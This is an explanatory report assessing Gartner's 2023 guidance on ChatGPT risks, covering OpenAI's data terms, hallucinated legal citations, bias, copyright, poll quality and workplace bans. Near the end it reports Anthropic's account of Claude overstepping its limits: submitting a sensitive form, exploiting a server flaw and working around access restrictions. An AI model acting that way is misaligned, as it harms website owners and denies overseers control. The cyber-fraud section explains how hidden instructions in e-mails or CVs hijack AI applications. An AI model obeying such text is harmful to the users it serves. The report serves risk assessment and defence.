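# Gartner's guidance to legal and compliance leaders on ChatGPT and generative AI risks

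## What Gartner published in 2023, and for whom

In 2023 Gartner, a research and advisory firm, published a series of advisories on the risks of employees using ChatGPT at work and the rules companies should set. It wrote them mainly for general counsel (GCs, the chief lawyers of companies), compliance officers and heads of human resources. Their wider subject was generative AI (GenAI), software that produces text, images or code on request, but they focused mostly on ChatGPT.

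### ChatGPT and its terms of use in early 2023

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Users type a question or instruction, called a prompt, and the program writes a reply. The service probably passed 100 million users in February 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds new data controls to ChatGPT and previews business version* (2023).

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), which SHRM, an association for HR professionals, described as an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text (its training data) and can answer in natural language. The model predicts how the text in front of it would continue rather than looking up an answer, so a false answer can read as smoothly as a true one. In *Your 7 Biggest Questions About ChatGPT, Answered*, McCartney (2023) listed further limits of the early 2023 version for Gartner's readers: its training data stopped at September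 2021, it could not cite its sources, and nobody had rigorously audited its privacy assurances.

The pressing question for a company's lawyers was what OpenAI did with prompts. Under the 14 March version of its *Terms of Use* (2023), OpenAI did not improve its services with material that came through its API, the interface a company's own software uses to send text to the model. It could use material from its other services, including ChatGPT, unless the user filled in a form to opt out. The terms also made users responsible for their content and capped OpenAI's liability at the fees of the past twelve months or $100, whichever was greater, so the cap for someone on the free version was $100.

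On 25 April 2023, OpenAI let every ChatGPT user turn off chat history (*New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT*). It would not train its models on conversations started with history off, and would delete them after 30 days. It also promised a business subscription whose data it would not train on by default. By 28 August, OpenAI's separate *Business terms* (2023) for companies covered the API and ChatGPT Enterprise, while individual use of ChatGPT stayed under the ordinary terms. Two employees of the same company could now be using ChatGPT under different contracts, one with a personal account and the other with a company licence. "Public tool" here means a chatbot open to anyone under consumer terms. Most of Gartner's warnings about confidentiality concern such tools.

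### Who pays for Gartner's research

Gartner's total revenue in 2023 was $5.9 billion, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. More than three quarters of it came from subscriptions, management told investors on a call transcribed by S&P Global Market Intelligence. Gartner had close to 15,000 client enterprises in about 90 countries and territories at the end of 2023, according to its *Form 10-K*, the annual filing it makes to the US securities regulator. A client normally subscribes for at least twelve months and gets access to written research, data and conversations with about 2,500 research experts.

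One Gartner sales unit serves IT departments and technology vendors, and another serves the rest of a company's functions, including HR and legal. Gartner reported in its fourth-quarter results that the second unit's contract value, its measure of subscription business, was $1.1 billion at the end of 2023. That value had grown 13% in a year, compared with 6% for the IT unit.

So Gartner was selling advice to the people it was warning. Its 10-K describes several "entry points" that lead clients to spend more, and says that the firm uses its brand to win new ones. By 2025 management was telling shareholders in the annual report that AI "creates a long-term growth runway" for the company because executives would need guidance for years, though contract value rose only 1% that year. This commercial interest is a good reason to look at the evidence behind each advisory before relying on it, but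 it doesn't make the advice wrong. Gartner also has commercial reasons not to be alarmist, since technology providers are customers too and a client who banned GenAI outright would need less help adopting it.

### Press releases and client reports

Most of what the public saw in 2023 was the free portion of research that Gartner sells. Anyone could read the release on six ChatGPT risks. At the end of it, Gartner directed paying clients to a report called "Quick Answer: What Should Legal and Compliance Leaders Know About ChatGPT Risks?" and everyone else to general material for executives on GenAI's opportunities and risks. Gartner also offered a downloadable report on ChatGPT's risks, with a web page that listed the first few and ended the list with "and more".

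Outsiders can read some of what Gartner writes for clients. Gartner posts abstracts of some reports. The page for *3 Steps Legal Should Take Before Adopting Generative AI* (2024), for example, has a summary and key findings but reserves the rest for subscribers. Other reports circulate as licensed reprints. The security firm Tevora posted *4 Ways Generative AI Will Impact CISOs and Their Teams* (D'Hoinne and Litan, 2023), which Gartner had marked "Licensed for Distribution" (a CISO is a chief information security officer).

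Gartner's *Content Compliance Policy* prescribes a disclaimer for companies that promote their inclusion in a report. The disclaimer describes Gartner's publications as the opinions of its research organisation, which readers should not construe "as statements of fact". Gartner's press releases don't include this wording, so even a lawyer who is careful to distinguish outside opinions from findings could easily miss that the six risks were Gartner's opinion.

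### The guidance in order of date

- 20 March: Bloomberg News' *Nearly Half of Firms Are Drafting Policies on ChatGPT Use* reported a Gartner poll of HR leaders. Eser Rizaoglu, a senior director analyst in Gartner's HR practice, commented on the results. The date comes from PYMNTS's *Nearly Half of HR Execs Want to Police ChatGPT*.
- 20 April: Avivah Litan answered questions on security in Gartner's *Why Trust and Security are Essential for the Future of Generative AI* (2023). The firm gave Litan's title, VP Analyst, but no practice, and addressed the piece to data and analytics leaders.
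- 18 May: Gartner (2023) named six ChatGPT risks for legal and compliance leaders to assess. Ron Friedmann, a senior director analyst in the Legal & Compliance Practice, spoke for the firm.
- 29 June: Gartner (2023) set out four areas in which legal leaders could prepare for AI regulation. The spokesperson was Laura Cohn, a senior principal in research, whom Lawyers Weekly's *The top 2 priorities shaping GCs' strategies until 2026* later placed in the legal and compliance practice.
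- Third quarter: in its magazine for executives, the *Gartner Business Quarterly*, Gartner (2023) ran longer articles on regulation and on employee policy. Cohn wrote the first with seven contributors, and the second with Stuart Strome, Anthony Mullen, Litan and Lauren Kornutick.
- 13 November: Gartner (2023) advised GCs on four decisions to make when writing a GenAI policy, again through Cohn.
- 13 December: Gartner (2023) published a survey of what worried legal, compliance and privacy leaders. Strome, a director of research in the Legal, Risk & Compliance Practice, presented it.

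### What the advice rested on

Friedmann asked legal leaders to judge whether the six risks were material to their companies, but the release contains no data and doesn't estimate how likely or how damaging any of them is. The closest it comes to a frequency is calling false answers "perhaps the most common issue". Friedmann mentioned "known cases" of bias without naming one. The only authority in the release that a reader could look up is a California law on chatbots.

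The rest is professional judgement, much of which had appeared a month earlier in Litan's interview, also without data. Litan had warned of fabricated answers, leaks of confidential data, copyright infringement and misuse by attackers. Friedmann's list dropped Litan's item on deepfakes, gave bias a separate entry and added consumer protection, roughly as one would expect when a firm adapts a security list for lawyers. Expert opinion of this sort can still be sound. OpenAI agreed on the most basic point when it told users in its March terms that output might be incorrect and advised them to have a person review it. But a GC with a limited budget could not tell from the release which risk to deal with first.

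The regulation advice is better supported, at least in its long form. For the quarterly, Cohn compared texts from five jurisdictions: the European Union's proposed AI Act, Canada's draft Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, China's interim measures on generative AI, a White House blueprint and a British white paper. The American and British documents were non-binding, and only the Chinese rules had an effective date (15 August 2023). Cohn quoted the EU proposal directly and footnoted the rest, so readers could check the claim that the texts shared principles. Cohn also drew on interviews with lawyers specialising in privacy, cybersecurity and AI.

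The free June release omits some of that support. In the quarterly, the lawyers forecast that EU and Canadian rules might not apply until at least 2025. The release attributes a similar forecast, about "many jurisdictions", to Cohn alone and doesn't mention interviews.

Gartner based its policy advice on an analysis of AI policies that companies and city governments had already adopted. This is a reasonable method for a new problem, since it shows what other organisations found workable enough to write down. It cannot show whether the policies prevented any harm, and in mid-2023 hardly any had existed long enough for anyone to find out. Gartner did not say how many policies it had read. It named only the City of Boston's, which it used twice as a model.

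The article made one claim about the public, that consumers want to know when a company uses GenAI to write its messages. Gartner based this on answers from 320 members of its consumer panel in February 2023, and cautioned in a footnote that such samples might not represent the general population. Cohn repeated the claim in the November release without the caution. Much of that release matches the quarterly's article nearly word for word, so it counts as a repeat of the same analysis. It also omits the distinction, emphasized in the longer article, between public tools and applications from a trusted supplier, although OpenAI had by then begun to offer companies separate terms.

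Three of the publications contain numbers, which vary in quality. The HR poll that Bloomberg reported had 62 respondents, a figure that SHRM published but Bloomberg left out. In the quarterly's opening letter, the editor, Judy Pasternak, cites "more than 2,500 executives we polled". That figure is consistent with the 2,544 responses Gartner received when it polled webinar attendees on 30 March and 21 April. The poll results, twenty-odd pages later, carry a note that they "should not be taken to represent all executives", because the respondents had shown an interest in AI by attending.

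For the survey it released in December, Gartner polled 179 legal, compliance and privacy leaders in September 2023, and 70% of them called the rapid adoption of GenAI a top concern. The survey measured worry among the people Gartner sells to, not how often GenAI had caused their companies trouble. The recommendations in the same release came from Gartner's experts rather than the respondents.

### How the six risks travelled

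The trade press republished the May release. Help Net Security's *6 ChatGPT risks for legal and compliance leaders* reproduced it almost verbatim, including the misspelling "occured" and a stray apostrophe in "it's outputs". Vumetric's *6 ChatGPT risks for legal and compliance leaders* (2023), an entry in a security-news listing, dates that reprint to 24 May, six days after the original. IDM's *Six ChatGPT Risks Legal and Compliance Leaders must Evaluate* is another near copy. A compliance officer who saw the same six risks on three websites might well have mistaken them for a consensus, though all three came from the May release.

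Campus Technology's *The Dark Side of ChatGPT*, from 2 June, at least reworded the text, but it added no source from outside Gartner and made the text less precise in places. Gartner had written that ChatGPT's training data "likely includes" copyrighted material, while Campus Technology wrote that internet data "by nature" includes it. Gartner had also said that prompts might enter the training data "if chat history is not disabled". That was accurate after OpenAI's change of 25 April, and readers could see exactly what to switch off. Campus Technology replaced the condition with "without the proper safeguards".

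## Assessing a company's exposure to the six risks

Friedmann wanted legal leaders to assess the six risks at their suppliers, and at the suppliers' suppliers, as well as in their own company.

### Fabricated answers

A language model predicts text rather than looking it up, so it can produce a plausible case name, court and page number for a decision that does not exist. Gartner recommended that employees check all output for accuracy, appropriateness and usefulness before accepting it.

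Court decisions are the best record of how such checks go in practice, because opponents and judges look up what a lawyer cites. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, maintains a public database of decisions that deal with AI-invented material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 by late November 2026. The quarterly number fell during the year, from 462 to 435 and then 376. Charlotin credits better models for most of the fall and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem.

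The fall may be smaller than it looks. By those figures, about 940 decisions date from before 2026, but the database held only 712 when Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) appeared on 29 December. Charlotin must have found the other 230 or so afterwards, and will probably find more from recent quarters.

Most of the Americans in the database were representing themselves. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 885 such entries in October 2026 and 587 that involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers were still increasing, from 207 in all of 2025 to 361 in 2026 by 12 October.

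Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings passed review without error, so these counts can't give a failure rate for human review. Individual rulings are more useful because judges describe what the reviewers did. In Lexos Media v. Overstock, one lawyer received two draft briefs on the day they were due and read both in full. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas recorded that no quotation or citation caught his attention, so he checked none of them and trusted the colleagues who had drafted the briefs. He had read only for sense, which was unlikely to reveal invented citations because they usually seem plausible.

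In Leiske v. Kidd, a lawyer at a Delaware firm used GenAI to revise a brief and left the checking to a paralegal. When the other side pointed out fabricated quotations, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false statements of law. Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, held that counsel cannot meet the duty to check by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". According to the commentator Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the court later ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500. Brinsa adds that the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and that the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

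An instruction to "review" output is too vague. The reviewer has to open each cited source and compare it with the claim, which may use up much of the time the tool saved. Specialist products need the same check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. A rule limited to chatbots would also miss AI answers in internet searches. One of these was apparently the source of a non-existent case that a British prosecutor cited to the High Court, according to a Guardian report quoted in the blogger guestposter's *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026).

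Companies also lack the hostile reader who caught the Delaware errors within five days. An internal memo is probably more like a scientific paper, whose readers seldom look up every reference. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were invented. Journals and preprint moderators caught only a fraction of them.

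### Data privacy and confidentiality

Friedmann warned that confidential text in a prompt might appear in answers to people outside the company. This can happen only if OpenAI trains a model on the conversation, the model retains the text, and another user writes a prompt that brings it out.

Researchers call a model's retention of its training data memorisation, and getting that data back out extraction. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) explains that not all memorised text can be extracted. Models trained to behave as chatbots tend not to reproduce their training data under standard tests, although researchers have got around this with jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) and with further training. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) reports that duplicates in the training data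 significantly increased leakage in experiments on Starcoder2, a family of models for writing code. A paragraph that one employee pastes once is therefore unlikely to resurface, though the risk is higher for a template or a password that hundreds of employees paste.

Friedmann's scenario is possible, but Gartner gave no example of it, and there are more ordinary ways for a chat to be exposed. In March 2023 a software bug unrelated to training let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI also allows authorised staff and contractors to see consumer content when they investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve models. It asks users not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used".

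OpenAI still does not train on data from business accounts or the API by default. It may still train on conversations from personal accounts, including the paid Plus and Pro plans, unless the user opts out. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the opt-out covers only new conversations, and if a user who has opted out rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation.

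Gartner's condition about disabling chat history is out of date because OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model* describes a separate switch for training. An employee who follows the old advice may look for the wrong setting. Gartner's main control, a ban on entering sensitive data into public tools, is less dated because it protects against leaks as well as the use of that data for training.

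### Bias

A model can pick up bias from its training data, or from records of past decisions that it learns to imitate. Friedmann thought nobody could eliminate bias completely. Gartner advised legal leaders to follow the laws on AI bias, have subject experts check that output was reliable, and set data quality controls with the audit and technology departments.

The leading American case concerns hiring software rather than a chatbot. In February 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants. He and four other plaintiffs allege that its tools discriminate by race, age and disability because they rely on biased data or copy employers' earlier discrimination, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). In May 2025 a federal court in San Francisco let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 or over. Bloomberg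 Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called the test for this step a "low bar". In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin again refused to dismiss most of the claims, according to Global Payroll Association's *[US] Judge denies Workday’s application to dismiss hiring bias allegations* (2026).

None of these rulings found that the software discriminates. The case matters to companies that buy such tools because of the court's theory of liability. The court accepted that Workday could be its customers' "agent" because they had plausibly delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to it, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). An employer that lets software reject people is still making hiring decisions and should expect to be held responsible for them.

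Gartner's controls are poorly suited to the risk of bias. A company that uses ChatGPT cannot set quality controls on OpenAI's training data. Expert review of individual answers doesn't help much either, because a single rejection can look reasonable even when the pattern across a thousand applicants is biased. An employer has to compare outcomes between groups to find that pattern, a step the release didn't mention.

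### Intellectual property

Gartner reasoned that ChatGPT was probably trained on copyrighted material, so its output could infringe copyright. Gartner told legal leaders to watch for changes in the law and to require users to check output for infringement.

Training and output raise separate legal questions, usually with different defendants. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in Bartz v. Anthropic that the AI developer's training on books was fair use, but that its keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement. The plaintiffs hadn't alleged that the model's answers copied their books, so the case had little bearing on companies that only use a chatbot.

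A Munich case from November 2025 is closer to the position of companies that use ChatGPT. The court ruled for GEMA, a music-rights society, over song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced, and held OpenAI rather than its users responsible for the output. That wouldn't necessarily protect a company that published the lyrics itself.

Researchers disagree about how readily models reproduce protected text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book after fine-tuning, which is additional training on chosen texts. Cooper rejects the figure because the paper counted any matching run of five words, while the usual standard for proving extraction is about 37. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, which may have given away some of the wording. But Cooper accepts that some models have memorised enormous amounts of copyrighted text, and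 that colleagues extracted an entire Harry Potter book from one of Meta's Llama models. The researchers were trying to recover books, so an employee who asks for a sales letter is much less likely to get somebody else's text, though it could happen.

Friedmann also complained that ChatGPT offered no source references. OpenAI has since added web search, with links to the pages ChatGPT consulted. These links help employees check facts but are much less help with copyright, because they don't show whether the wording came from a book in the training data. Few employees would recognise a passage from a book they haven't read, so for anything the company will publish, "scrutinise" should mean running the text through a search or a plagiarism checker.

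### Cyber fraud

Gartner put two threats under this heading. One was criminals using ChatGPT to mass-produce false information such as fake reviews. The other was prompt injection, which Gartner described as tricking a model into tasks it wasn't intended for, such as writing malware.

The version that should worry a company most is missing from that description. An outsider can hide an instruction in an e-mail, a web page or a CV and wait for someone else's AI application to read it. This works because the application receives its operator's instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and has no dependable way to tell them apart. An employee who asked for a summary may have done nothing wrong and may see nothing unusual.

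Developers have made prompt injection attacks harder, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that they might never be fully preventable, because models do not separate instructions from data as conventional software can. It is sensible to assume that some will succeed and to limit what the application can access or do.

Gartner's controls were limited by comparison. Friedmann suggested that legal leaders discuss with the owners of cyber risk "whether or when" to send security staff a memo. A memo can alert people to prompt injection, but it can't restrict what the software does. He also recommended auditing the sources the company uses for due diligence, its background checks on partners and suppliers. This is a reasonable response to fake reviews and false company information.

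### Consumer protection

Friedmann warned that a company may lose customers' trust and face charges of unfair practice if it lets them believe they are talking to a person. Gartner advised companies to comply with the relevant laws and make appropriate disclosures. Its only example was California's chatbot law (SB 1001), which it said requires organisations to disclose clearly and conspicuously that they are using a bot "in certain consumer interactions".

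California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot online only when the intent is to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity. There must also be a purpose of knowingly deceiving that person about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a commercial transaction or influence a vote. Anyone who discloses the bot clearly and conspicuously is not liable. A support bot that truthfully reports when a parcel will arrive probably doesn't break the law, even without a label.

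Gartner's paraphrase is closer to AB 410, a bill that California didn't pass. The bill would have required a bot to identify itself before any interaction, according to the legislation tracker LegiPlex, but a committee held it in August 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB410*). The mistake matters little for a company, which would over-comply by adding one line of text to a chat window. But a lawyer who relied on the paraphrase would misjudge what a claimant has to prove.

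Newer rules come closer to a general duty to disclose AI use. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the bot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, but it exempts bots used only for customer service. The European Union's AI Act covers ordinary business bots. From 2 August 2026, Article 50 requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty applies even if there is no intent to deceive. Because it falls on the provider, a company that builds a support bot on OpenAI's API and offers it under its own name should check whether it counts as a provider.

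### Ranking the risks, and software that acts

Gartner numbered the six risks but did not rank them, and no single ranking would suit every company. False citations are the greatest risk for a law firm, while a retailer with a support bot might start by making sure customers know they are talking to a bot. A legal department can rank the risks for its own company by listing what employees use the tool for and asking, for each use, who would notice an error and how soon.

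The other gap has become more serious since 2023. Apart from the reference to prompt injection, Friedmann described a program that writes text for a person to read and then use or discard. Companies now also run agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. If an agent sends a form before a person reviews it, the review comes too late.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes such cases. Its model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, and the cases come from its own tests and internal use, not from customers.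 According to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. It did this rather than tell staff to review Claude's work more carefully. For agents, the counterpart of Friedmann's review rule is to limit access and require human approval before any step the company cannot undo.

Gartner's later advice touches on both gaps. In April 2026, Gartner (2026) urged general counsel to consider AI-specific insurance because insurers were increasingly excluding AI from ordinary policies. The liabilities it listed as insurable include three from the 2023 list: hallucinations, bias and intellectual property infringement. Gartner mentions harmful actions by AI agents only as an example under physical damage, a category that would not obviously cover a wrongly submitted form.

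Gartner also told GCs to review existing policies for gaps and to lead a company-wide assessment of what AI failures could cost in fines, lawsuits and damage to reputation. They could then show this assessment to insurers. The assessment would also give a legal department a basis for deciding which risks to deal with first.

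## Deciding whether to block ChatGPT, and what the polls showed

Once a company has assessed the risks, it has to decide whether staff may use ChatGPT at all. Several large banks decided against it in early 2023. That February, Gartner polled HR leaders on what their companies were doing.

### The February 2023 poll of HR leaders

Of the 62 HR leaders surveyed, 48% were working on guidance about ChatGPT, 34% planned no policy, and 3% had banned the tool for any business purpose. Bloomberg News reported the 3% figure and rounded versions of the other two in March. The exact shares come from *Companies Consider How to Regulate ChatGPT in the Workplace*, from NYSSCPA, the New York accountants' society, and the number of respondents comes from SHRM's *How to Create the Best ChatGPT Policies*.

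About 30 people were working on guidance, 21 planned none and two had banned ChatGPT. If each person gave one response, that leaves nine, presumably the ones who Bloomberg says had only warned staff that the chatbot's answers might be unreliable and not confidential.

The estimate for bans is weak because it rests on two people out of 62, and a third would have raised it from 3% to 5%. A 95% confidence interval shows this uncertainty as a range, calculated so that it would contain the true share in about 95 of 100 random samples. The simplest formula puts the lower limit for bans below zero, which is impossible. The Wilson formula, which is more reliable for small counts, gives roughly 1% to 11% for bans, 23% to 46% for no planned policy and 36% to 61% for guidance in progress.

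Even these ranges overstate the poll's precision. The formula accounts only for chance variation in a random sample, and neither Bloomberg nor SHRM reported how Gartner found its 62 respondents. If people answered because they were already worried about ChatGPT, the true shares could lie well outside the ranges, and a larger sample with the same bias wouldn't fix that.

Bloomberg's headline, "Nearly Half of Firms Are Drafting Policies on ChatGPT Use", generalized from 30 HR leaders to nearly half of all firms, although the article's first sentence correctly limited the claim to the people polled. "Drafting policies" was also a generous description of these leaders' answer, which NYSSCPA quotes as "guidance isn't yet finalized". Gartner's Eser Rizaoglu thought they were probably still asking which roles could use ChatGPT and whether to ban it completely.

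Rizaoglu suggested that the third who planned no policy might consider ChatGPT irrelevant to their industry or a passing trend, or might think guidance was a job for the legal or IT department. The 3% figure may be too low, because an IT department can block a website without involving HR, and some respondents may not have known about a block at their own company.

The bans in the news at the time came mostly from Wall Street. Bloomberg listed Bank of America, Citigroup, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo. JPMorgan Chase also restricted ChatGPT, according to EMARKETER's *Citi’s AI rules for employees demonstrate more workflow modernization in banking*. The hedge fund Citadel instead negotiated for a licence covering the whole firm. The six banks are consistent with a figure of 3%, since banks are a small and heavily regulated part of the economy. But a reader who knew only the headlines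 would have thought bans much more common than Gartner's respondents reported.

### Other counts of bans and of undisclosed use

Later surveys produced much higher figures. In Cisco's *More than 1 in 4 Organizations Banned Use of GenAI* (2024), 27% of 2,600 privacy and security professionals said their organisation had banned GenAI, at least temporarily. Limits short of a ban were more common, with 61% restricting which tools staff could use and 63% restricting what data they could enter. Even so, 48% admitted entering non-public company information.

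BlackBerry's *75% of Organizations Worldwide Set to Ban ChatGPT and Generative AI Apps* (2023) gives the highest figure. The 75% covers organisations "implementing or considering" a ban, so it counts companies that had only discussed one along with those that had blocked the site. Of this group, 61% intended the ban to be long-term or permanent. OnePoll conducted the survey of 2,000 IT executives in eight countries in June and July 2023, according to The Decoder's *75% of companies consider banning ChatGPT and generative AI services*.

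BlackBerry sells software for managing work devices and Cisco sells security products, so both benefit when customers believe that ChatGPT is dangerous and that their own competitors are acting. Cisco's 27% is still the more useful number because it counts bans already in place. It may differ from Gartner's 3% because Cisco published eleven months after Gartner's poll, when more companies had imposed bans, and because it asked people who were more likely than HR leaders to know about a technical block.

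Fishbowl, a social network for professionals, polled its members about using AI at work. NYSSCPA reports that 43% had used AI tools for work and that 68% of those had not told their boss, or about 29% of all respondents. The 68% figure is based on 5,067 people who used AI at work, according to SHRM's *AI in Workplace Is Like the Wild West* (2023). The sample is large, but it includes only members of a social network who chose to respond, so it may not represent workers in general. Those who had not told their boss were not necessarily breaking a ban, since many employers had no rule on ChatGPT in early 2023 and few people tell their boss about every website they use.

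### Polls on concern and investment

Three larger Gartner polls from 2023 are about concern or investment, and nobody should cite them as evidence that companies restricted ChatGPT.

In May, Gartner (2023) asked 249 senior risk executives about 20 emerging risks. The mass availability of GenAI came second at 66%, behind the viability of suppliers and other third parties at 67%, a difference of two or three people. The item covered more than employees' use of chatbots, since Gartner's discussion of it included hackers who trick GenAI into producing ransomware. Like the May survey, the September survey of 179 legal, compliance and privacy leaders measured how worried respondents were.

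The 2,544 people who answered Gartner's webinar polls in the spring were more optimistic. According to Gartner (2023), 45% reported that publicity about ChatGPT had led them to increase investment in AI. It also found that 68% thought the benefits of GenAI outweighed the risks, while only 5% thought the reverse. Gartner cautioned that these respondents were not representative, as it did in its quarterly. Bloomberg's report on the 62 HR leaders did not include this caution.

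Gartner still surveys risk managers every quarter. In spring 2026, its 316 respondents ranked AI's ability to discover software vulnerabilities as their top concern (Gartner, 2026). By the third quarter, two newer concerns had entered the top five: a miscalculated AI strategy and displacement by competitors through AI (Gartner, 2026).

### Gartner's case against blocking

In McCartney's FAQ, last updated in April 2023, Gartner recommended that companies set a policy on ChatGPT instead of blocking it. Its reasoning was that knowledge workers were probably using ChatGPT already, and a ban might lead to "shadow" use while giving the company "a false sense of compliance". People now use the term "shadow AI" for employees' use of AI tools that their employer has not approved or does not know about.

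Stuart Strome made the same case more forcefully in December, warning in the release on Gartner's survey of legal leaders that "draconian policies" would probably harm competitiveness and encourage staff to use GenAI illicitly on their personal devices. In her November advice on who may approve which uses, Laura Cohn also assumed that a company would allow some.

Avivah Litan appeared to disagree. In *Should IT Block the Use of ChatGPT, Generative AI Tools?*, Comeau (2023) reported on Litan's April interview and described blocking ChatGPT altogether as "a viable option, according to Gartner". He contrasted this with the view of Jason Wong, another Gartner analyst, who wanted IT leaders to monitor use and talk openly with users rather than deny them the tool.

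But Litan never called a total block a viable option in the interview that Gartner published. Litan advised companies to catch unsanctioned use with existing security controls, such as firewalls that block access, systems that search event logs for violations, and gateways that monitor for disallowed API connections. For companies using ChatGPT unmodified, Litan recommended manually reviewing all output and banning questions that expose sensitive data. Both measures make sense only if employees can use ChatGPT. The firewall example is ambiguous, because a firewall that blocks ChatGPT also stops permitted uses, and Litan did not explain when a company should block it. Overall, the analysts mostly gave the same advice but emphasized different parts of it.

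The warning about personal devices is plausible. A company can block a website on its own network and laptops, but it doesn't control an employee's phone. If the employee pastes a contract into a personal ChatGPT account on that phone, the text falls under consumer terms and the company has no record of it.

But a block also makes ChatGPT harder to use. Few people will move a forty-page contract to their phone just to get a summary, and some will obey a rule simply because it is a rule. A ban could therefore hide some use and still reduce the amount of confidential text that leaves the company. Finding out which effect is larger would require comparing leaks at similar companies with and without bans, and Gartner published no such comparison with its warnings.

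### Surveys of shadow AI

Later surveys at least confirm that many employees ignore prohibitions. Gartner (2025) surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2025, and 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public GenAI tools. This threshold is low, since suspecting a single employee was enough to meet it. Gartner also predicted that more than 40% of enterprises would have a security or compliance incident linked to shadow AI by 2030, but did not explain in the release how it arrived at that figure.

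Employees' own admissions are more direct evidence. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* that two-thirds of office workers surveyed by PagerDuty, a software company, admitted to secretly using banned AI tools.

Strome would have expected these results, but shadow AI is also common where employers provide AI, which is a problem for his argument. An analyst's survey reported in TechTarget's *With shadow AI, sometimes the cure is worse than the disease* found that 79% of organisations officially supported services such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, yet 53% of knowledge workers admitted using unsanctioned tools. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, October 2026) reported on a survey by the office-technology company Ricoh in which half of workers used unapproved tools every month.

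Shadow AI has not declined as employers have supplied their own tools, which suggests that bans were not its main cause. Some employees may prefer the chatbot they use at home, or may not know which tools their employer has approved. A company that lifts a ban can't assume that its staff will use only the approved product.

### What became of the early bans

Most of the early bans seem to have gone. In its survey of about 5,200 professionals in September 2025, Cisco (2026) found that outright bans had "declined sharply", with its chart showing a fall from 28% to 7% in a year. The chart's caption combines bans with limits on data entry, but the percentages probably refer to bans alone, because 28% is close to the 27% in Cisco's earlier survey, where a much larger share had data limits. Cisco cautioned that nearly doubling its sample might cause minor variances, but a fall of 21 points is larger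 than that. It suggested that companies had found blanket bans hard to enforce, though this was its own interpretation.

Samsung Electronics is the best-known case of a company blocking ChatGPT. *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023) reported that the company banned AI chatbots in May 2023, about a month after Korean media described leaks by its staff. One employee had reportedly given ChatGPT confidential source code to get help with a faulty database, and another had shared an entire meeting to get minutes. Samsung soon clarified that the ban was temporary and promised staff its own tools for translating and summarising documents.

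Three years later, Samsung became one of OpenAI's largest business customers. OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced that all Samsung employees in Korea, and everyone in its consumer-devices division worldwide, would get access to ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex, a tool that writes software. AI News' *Samsung opens ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex access after AI restrictions* (2026) connected the deal with the earlier ban. Samsung may have had other motives, since it is also working with OpenAI to supply memory chips.

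The banks moved sooner. Citigroup gave about 150,000 employees its own assistant, Citi Assist, at the end of 2024, according to Fortune (2025), and later required most staff to take training in writing prompts. Goldman Sachs launched an assistant across the firm in June 2025, when about 10,000 employees were already using it, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail (2025). The business school IMD says it lets employees choose among approved models, including OpenAI's, so Goldman was again allowing the technology it had banned, but under its own controls.

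The bans at Samsung, Citigroup and Goldman therefore look more like temporary measures than mistakes. When the banks acted, OpenAI had not yet launched ChatGPT Enterprise, and a company that disliked the consumer terms had few alternatives. A total ban is harder to justify now that companies can buy access on better terms.

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in March 2025 that some organisations still banned ChatGPT, particularly government agencies and companies in regulated industries. The security specialists it interviewed disagreed about blocking. Upchurch, of the software company SAS, preferred to "kill with kindness". Morey Haber of BeyondTrust, which sells access controls, recommended having staff sign a policy, then using technical controls to block AI sites except approved ones. Haber's approach avoids the worst of what Gartner feared in 2023, because employees who lose access to the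 public chatbot can still use an approved one.

### The AI tools that Gartner wanted blocked

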